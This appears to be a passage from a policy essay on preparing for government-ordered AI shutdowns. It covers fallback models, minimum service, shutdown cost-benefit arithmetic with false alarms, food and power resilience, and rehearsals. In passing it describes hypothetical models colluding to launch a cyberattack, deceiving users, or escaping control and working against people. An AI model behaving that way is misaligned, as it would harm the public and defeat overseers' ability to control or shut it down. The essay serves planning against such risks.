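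His third safeguard is to keep essential records where the AI agent cannot change or delete them. Institutions would hold offline copies and practise restoring them. Individuals would have a right to keep usable copies of their critical medical and financial records in a separate "vault". A patient could then show a new doctor her list of medicines even if the hospital's system was down or its records were wrong. The doctor would still need to check when the patient last updated the copy.

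### Safe fallback

An earlier proposal, "safe fallback", puts more of the work on AI providers. Regulators would require a plan for switching off a dangerous model quickly without seriously damaging the work that depends on it. Users would usually move to a weaker but more trustworthy model, or to a system without AI, until the provider fixed the fault. The provider and its customers would agree on the steps and test them in advance.

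The proposal gives the example of a company that uses a new model to watch for cyberattacks. When the provider receives credible reports that copies of the model are colluding to launch an attack, it notifies customers and immediately sends their requests to the previous model, with the prompts adjusted to suit it. The provider also monitors more strictly for attempts to bypass its safeguards, and the customer puts human security experts on call. The provider restores the new model once it has found and fixed the problem.

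The argument for a legal requirement is that the provider and its customers may spend too little on being able to switch the model off, because they receive the income from leaving it on, while a catastrophe would also harm people far beyond them. Hospitals already have to keep backup power for a similar reason. The proposal is only a sketch, and it does not say which models are trustworthy enough to serve as the fallback.

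Safe fallback works best when a provider withdraws one model, because the provider can move thousands of customers to an older one at once. If all frontier models stop, including the older ones, minimum service works better, because only the organisations that deliver the services can keep them going.

### Costs and small firms

Safe fallback may cost a provider less than it seems, because withdrawing a new model frees the chips that ran it to run the old one. The provider still has to maintain the old model's software and test it regularly, and the old model may need more chips for each request. Minimum service costs more because hospitals need staff who can work without AI, though keeping two radiologists prepared costs much less than keeping eight.

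Continuity is harder for small firms. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that small firms are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models, while large companies can afford a wider range. A village clinic with one doctor and one receptionist cannot keep a reserve team. The AI Kill Switch Act does nothing for small users of AI, though it protects small developers through its $500 million revenue threshold and directs the Secretary to consider the burden on small businesses when updating who is covered.

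Exempting the clinic from minimum-service requirements would save it money but leave its patients unprotected. It would be better for the AI provider to supply and test the first fallback for small customers, since it can do this once for all of them. The health service could then arrange shared help for several clinics, with enough staff to cover them all at once.

In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data-security products, so it has an interest in such findings.

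### When the older model has the same fault

The previous model may share the new one's fault, because developers often reuse training data, methods and safeguards. For example, in June Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. If the danger was that a model could find those flaws, moving users to Opus 4.8 did not remove it.

A weaker model with the same fault can still be safer, because if it tries to deceive its users, it may do so less skilfully, and people may catch it sooner. But it may also do the work less well. In the cyberattack example, the company would have a weaker defence just when it expected an attack, so the plan also calls in human experts.

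The provider therefore has to test the older model for the specific fault before relying on it, which could take hours or days. Customers need conventional software or staff to cover that time. They can also avoid the problem by using an older model from the start. Mondaq recommends this for business processes that don't need the newest model, since older models often work just as well and governments are less likely to order them switched off.

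### Wrongful orders

A government with the power to switch AI off could use that power against a company it dislikes, or act too soon on weak evidence. Mondaq reports that US technology companies want a law with objective criteria, because political pressure can influence export-control orders like the one in June.

The AI Kill Switch Act provides some protection by defining the incidents that justify an order and requiring the Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. It also lets the company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the order stays in force while the company waits, and the request for reconsideration fails if the Secretary does not reply within five days. The bill gives users no right of appeal and sets no expiry date for orders.

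Under Perez's proposal, a shutdown order would have to give reasons, name the activity it stops and limit disruption to other users. It would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. The order would also have to state the conditions for restarting the system and who may certify that the company has met them. Perez wants systems to verify every stop command, since an attacker could otherwise shut down a service by posing as the government.

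Better fallbacks reduce the harm of a wrongful shutdown order, but they may make officials more willing to issue one. If hospitals and banks can manage for a week without a model, switching it off carries less political risk. Expiry dates on orders and prompt court review therefore matter more as services become better prepared.

### Who pays

For now, users bear most of the loss. Anthropic's standard terms let the company suspend its service when the law prohibits providing it, and exclude any liability for the consequences. The AI Kill Switch Act does not provide for compensation. Mondaq advises customers to negotiate for better terms, but small customers who buy a standard product have little power to do so. Mondaq also suggests considering insurance, since some policies cover income lost when IT systems fail.

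Making the provider compensate customers for losses from a shutdown would give it a reason to release safer models, but also a reason to hide a fault or delay a shutdown, especially if thousands of customers could claim. The case for making the government pay is much stronger if a court finds its shutdown order unlawful, because then neither the provider nor its customers caused the loss.

Full compensation would also weaken the incentive to prepare. Suppose a clinic without a fallback loses $10,000 a day in a shutdown, while a similar clinic with one loses $2,000. If the government covered all losses for ten days, it would pay the first clinic $100,000 and the second $20,000, and a fallback would save neither clinic any money. If it instead paid each clinic a fixed $2,000 a day, the prepared clinic would lose nothing during the shutdown, and the unprepared one would lose $80,000.

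## Preparing for a shutdown that takes networks or power with it

A clinic whose doctor can work without AI is ready for most shutdown orders, but not for one that also cuts its telephone line and electricity. Authorities might give such an order if an AI system were running outside anyone's control and they could not tell which machines it was using. They would have to switch off equipment that many people rely on, which would also harm people who had never used AI.

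In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for emergencies in which regaining control of an AI system is either extremely costly or impossible. No response plan would help where it is impossible, so he wants governments to prevent those cases through stronger security. For the costly cases, he sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

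| Class | What goes off | Who decides | Likely effect on people who don't use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Usually the developer | Small |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, autonomous robots | National authorities, sometimes in several countries | Payments, deliveries and communications fail in places |
| 2 | Power, production and other critical infrastructure over a wide area | The highest political level | Food, water and medical care fail, possibly for billions of people |

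Some emergencies would be accidents, for example if thousands of AI agents reacted to one another too fast for people to intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for these, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. If a system is actively working against people, he recommends escalating in steps. Each step would require higher authority and stay in force until responders verified that the danger was gone. He considers automatic triggers a poor fit for Class 2 because a false alarm would itself cause a catastrophe.

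Gruetzemacher also calls for "resilience to containment measures", which means preparing food, medicine, power and government so that people can survive a Class 1 or Class 2 shutdown. Leaders are slower to stop a system they depend on, and he expects preparation to make them quicker. He adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI system from trying to take control. This claim is more speculative, since nobody knows how such a system would weigh the risk.

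### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Suppose a shutdown costs C and has a chance p of averting a loss L. On average it averts p × L, so it is worth ordering if

p > C / L

If the shutdown costs $1 trillion (C) and L is $20 trillion, the threshold is 5%. By Jason Furman's figures, $1 trillion is about 11 days of American output. If preparation halves the cost of the shutdown, the threshold falls to 2.5%.

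| Cost of the shutdown | Threshold if the loss is $5 trillion | If it is $20 trillion | If it is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| $1 trillion | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| $2 trillion | 40% | 10% | 2% |

Gruetzemacher uses a rougher test, which would allow each class of shutdown once the incident has done about as much damage as the shutdown itself would do. This leaves out the chance that the shutdown fails. It could also make leaders wait too long, because a shutdown can avert only future damage. An incident that has cost almost nothing so far may still justify a $1 trillion shutdown if it is likely to cost $20 trillion next week.

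The cost also depends on how long the shutdown lasts, which leaders will not know when they order it. Gruetzemacher warns that if they restore service before removing the threat, they will face the same threat again. Suppose a shutdown costs $50 billion on the first day, and each later day costs 10% more than the day before as reserves run down. An 11-day shutdown would cost about $0.9 trillion and a 20-day shutdown $2.9 trillion, which would raise the threshold from about 5% to 14%.

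### False alarms

The chance p is the chance that the danger is real multiplied by the chance that the shutdown would stop it. Suppose a real emergency occurs in 1% of years, and monitors catch 90% of these emergencies but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Over 1,000 years there would be 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about 8.3% of alarms would be true. If a shutdown works half the time, p is 4.2%.

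If a shutdown costs $1 trillion, leaders who follow the rule would ignore every alarm, including the true ones. At half that cost, the threshold is 2.5%, so they would act on every alarm, and 11 of every 12 shutdowns would be responses to false alarms. Over the 1,000 years, 108 shutdowns would cost $54 trillion and avert $90 trillion of losses, a net gain of $36 billion a year. Preparations that halve the cost of a shutdown would therefore be worth buying for less than $36 billion a year.

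Better monitoring could have the same effect. If the monitors raised half as many false alarms, p would rise to 7.7%, and a shutdown would be worth ordering even if it cost $1 trillion.

Officials also need to agree on what counts as an emergency. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that definitions of "loss of control" differ on basic points, such as whether people could ever regain control. They warn that this confusion could encourage false alarms over lesser incidents.

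A false alarm in 1979 shows the value of starting with steps that are easy to reverse. On 9 November, the headquarters of North American air defence mistakenly sent out a recording of a simulated missile attack, and American fighter aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026). The aircraft carried no nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level.

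By the same logic, officials could isolate one data centre on weak evidence while they check whether a larger shutdown is necessary. If isolating it costs $100 million, a 1 in 200,000 chance of averting a $20 trillion loss is enough to justify it. But Gruetzemacher concedes that confirmation may not come quickly, and a Class 2 order needs very strong evidence.

### Estimates that nobody trusts

The rule requires numbers that experts disagree on. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) collected estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The researcher Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99.99% and Anthropic's Dario Amodei at 10–25%, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose figure is 10–20%, said anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". These guesses also concern the whole future of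 AI, whereas p concerns one order on one day.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts face a deeper difficulty because they have not imagined many of the possible disasters. People tend to infer future risks only from past experience, and no past AI incident comes close to a $20 trillion loss. The paper proposes systematically writing and refining catastrophic scenarios before assigning probabilities to them.

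The rule also fails if L includes human extinction. Someone who values that loss at a million trillion dollars would order a $1 trillion shutdown on a one-in-a-million hunch, and such hunches will keep arising. Leaders therefore need a minimum standard of evidence about the current incident, however large the possible loss.

### Feeding people when industry stops

Researchers have studied food more than any other need. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models harvests after a worldwide loss of electricity. In this scenario, factories stop making fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and most electric irrigation pumps stop. Farmers ration existing stocks in the first year, and after that they have only manure and working animals.

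| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soya beans | 15% | 42% |

These four crops supply 57% of the calories people eat. Yields could fall by up to 75% in heavily industrialised farming regions such as central Europe, but by only about 26% on average in Africa, where farmers use fewer industrial inputs. Losses would probably be larger, because the model leaves out seed supply and crop varieties. By comparison, *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) reports that worldwide falls of more than 5% have been rare since 1961. Food stocks seldom last longer than a year.

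Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, fed these yield losses into a model of world trade and found that most countries would also lose 25–50% of their food imports. For wheat, most would lose 20–30%, but some African and European countries would lose 40–60%.

The trade model optimistically assumes that a country whose harvest falls by 30% also exports 30% less. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30. After a 30% fall, it would harvest 70 tonnes and, in the model, export 21. If it fed its own people first, it would export nothing. The model also leaves out the wider effects of losing industry, so it doesn't show whether ships could sail or buyers could pay.

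Both studies assume damage that lasts for years, partly because a replacement for a large power transformer can take 12 to 24 months to make. Most ordered shutdowns would be less severe, because a government that switches off an intact grid can switch it on again. Two weeks without power would do limited harm to crops unless it interrupted planting, irrigation or harvesting. Warehouses would still have food, but shops could not take card payments, keep food cold or order more. A plan for a short shutdown therefore needs cash, fuel for lorries and power for cold stores, though neither study estimates how much these would help.

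In a longer power outage, the best-known ideas for emergency food would be little help. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers how the United States could feed itself without farms or trade, but with its factories undamaged. A loss of power would stop the factories but leave the farms. Moersdorf and colleagues point out that most emergency foods, such as protein grown on natural gas or sugar made from wood, depend on industry in some way. People would have to farm differently and eat the maize and soya they now feed to animals.

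Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start because the research already exists, but he says no state has acted on it.

### Medicine, power and government

Gruetzemacher lists medical supplies and power as priorities but leaves the detailed planning to others. He notes that cold countries could be especially vulnerable to a loss of natural gas in winter.

The first reserve to run out sets the deadline for ending a shutdown. Suppose a city's hospitals have generator fuel for 14 days and medicines for 10, but its waterworks can run for only 4. Leaders then have 4 days to deal with the AI system, and more fuel for the hospitals would not extend that. Extending the waterworks' reserve to 10 days would give them 10 days. Officials can find such gaps only by comparing reserves across services that usually plan separately.

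Electricity, communications, transport and health care also depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a wider collapse is not automatic, because backup equipment, alternative suppliers and skilled staff can contain the failure.

Gruetzemacher suggests that in some cases responders could restore electricity while leaving networks disconnected. A hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines could then resume most of its care, while one that keeps everything in the cloud would still be working on paper. Local records would also help during an ordinary network failure, which is much more likely.

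Governments need to keep working too. Without their usual networks, officials must still be able to give orders, check that people have carried them out, and cancel them. Gruetzemacher doubts that existing plans for keeping governments running in a disaster would cope with a nationwide crisis. He also argues that a recovery should preserve people's ability to change course. Restoring electricity quickly would be a poor result if emergency rule left fewer people in control.

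### What governments and companies have rehearsed

The exercises reported so far mostly concern attacks that use AI or target it. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held the federal government's first exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours discussing how to share information and respond together (HS Today, *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*). In October 2026 G7 finance ministers agreed to simulate AI-driven cyberattacks and use the results to revise their emergency manuals (The Straits Times, *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*).

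On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that two government bodies and the National Cyber Security Centre would develop ways to contain incidents in which AI agents escape control (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The government thinks such incidents could move too fast and spread too far for its existing emergency arrangements (Qazinform, *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*). But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the plans contained no new power, no timetable and no duty on AI developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

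In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event (reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). They expect a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning focuses mainly on how to educate members of Congress afterwards. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and do not treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

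The companies therefore expect to lose the same services that a Class 1 or Class 2 shutdown would cut. A waterworks that can run for 10 days on its own is ready for either, and for a severe storm, so the chance of an AI shutdown does not have to be the only reason to prepare. Jackson (2026) makes a related argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND. He expects smaller AI accidents to become routine, and thinks a country that limits the damage from them could gain more from AI in the long run than one that adopted it first.

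### Carelessness, borders and missing figures

Preparation could backfire if companies released riskier systems because they believed society could easily survive switching them off. In the earlier example, preparation lowers the average yearly loss from $200 billion to $164 billion. If the added risk raised the yearly chance of an emergency from 1% to just over 1.3%, that gain would disappear, even before counting what the preparations cost. Nobody would be likely to notice such a small change in time. Safety rules for new systems therefore have to stay as strict as they would be without the preparations.

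In the same example, leaders who acted on every alarm because shutdowns had become less disruptive would also impose a needless shutdown about once a decade. After two or three of these, people might refuse to comply with a necessary one.

National plans have a further weakness, because an AI system can run in many countries at once. In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for a power to shut down AI in an emergency, saying that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also said that switching off access in one country would do little to protect it (TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). Gruetzemacher accepts that no nation could manage a widely distributed incident without other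 countries' cooperation unless it violated their sovereignty.

A country acting alone suffers all the damage from its own shutdown, with a much smaller chance of success. If that chance fell from 50% to 5% in the earlier example, p in the rule would fall from 4.2% to 0.4%, far too low to justify the order. This is a strong argument against relying on a national off switch, but only a weak one against preparing, because Britain would need food, medicine and power just as much if another government's shutdown cut off its imports or the foreign data centres it uses.

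Nobody knows what C is, and that is the hardest objection to answer. Gruetzemacher gives no figure for any class, and the food studies estimate harvests and trade after years of damage, not the cost of a week without networks. A government could start with small tests. It could disconnect a few hospitals, shops and waterworks from outside networks for a day, with staff ready to reconnect them at once, and record which services failed first and how much work each site lost.
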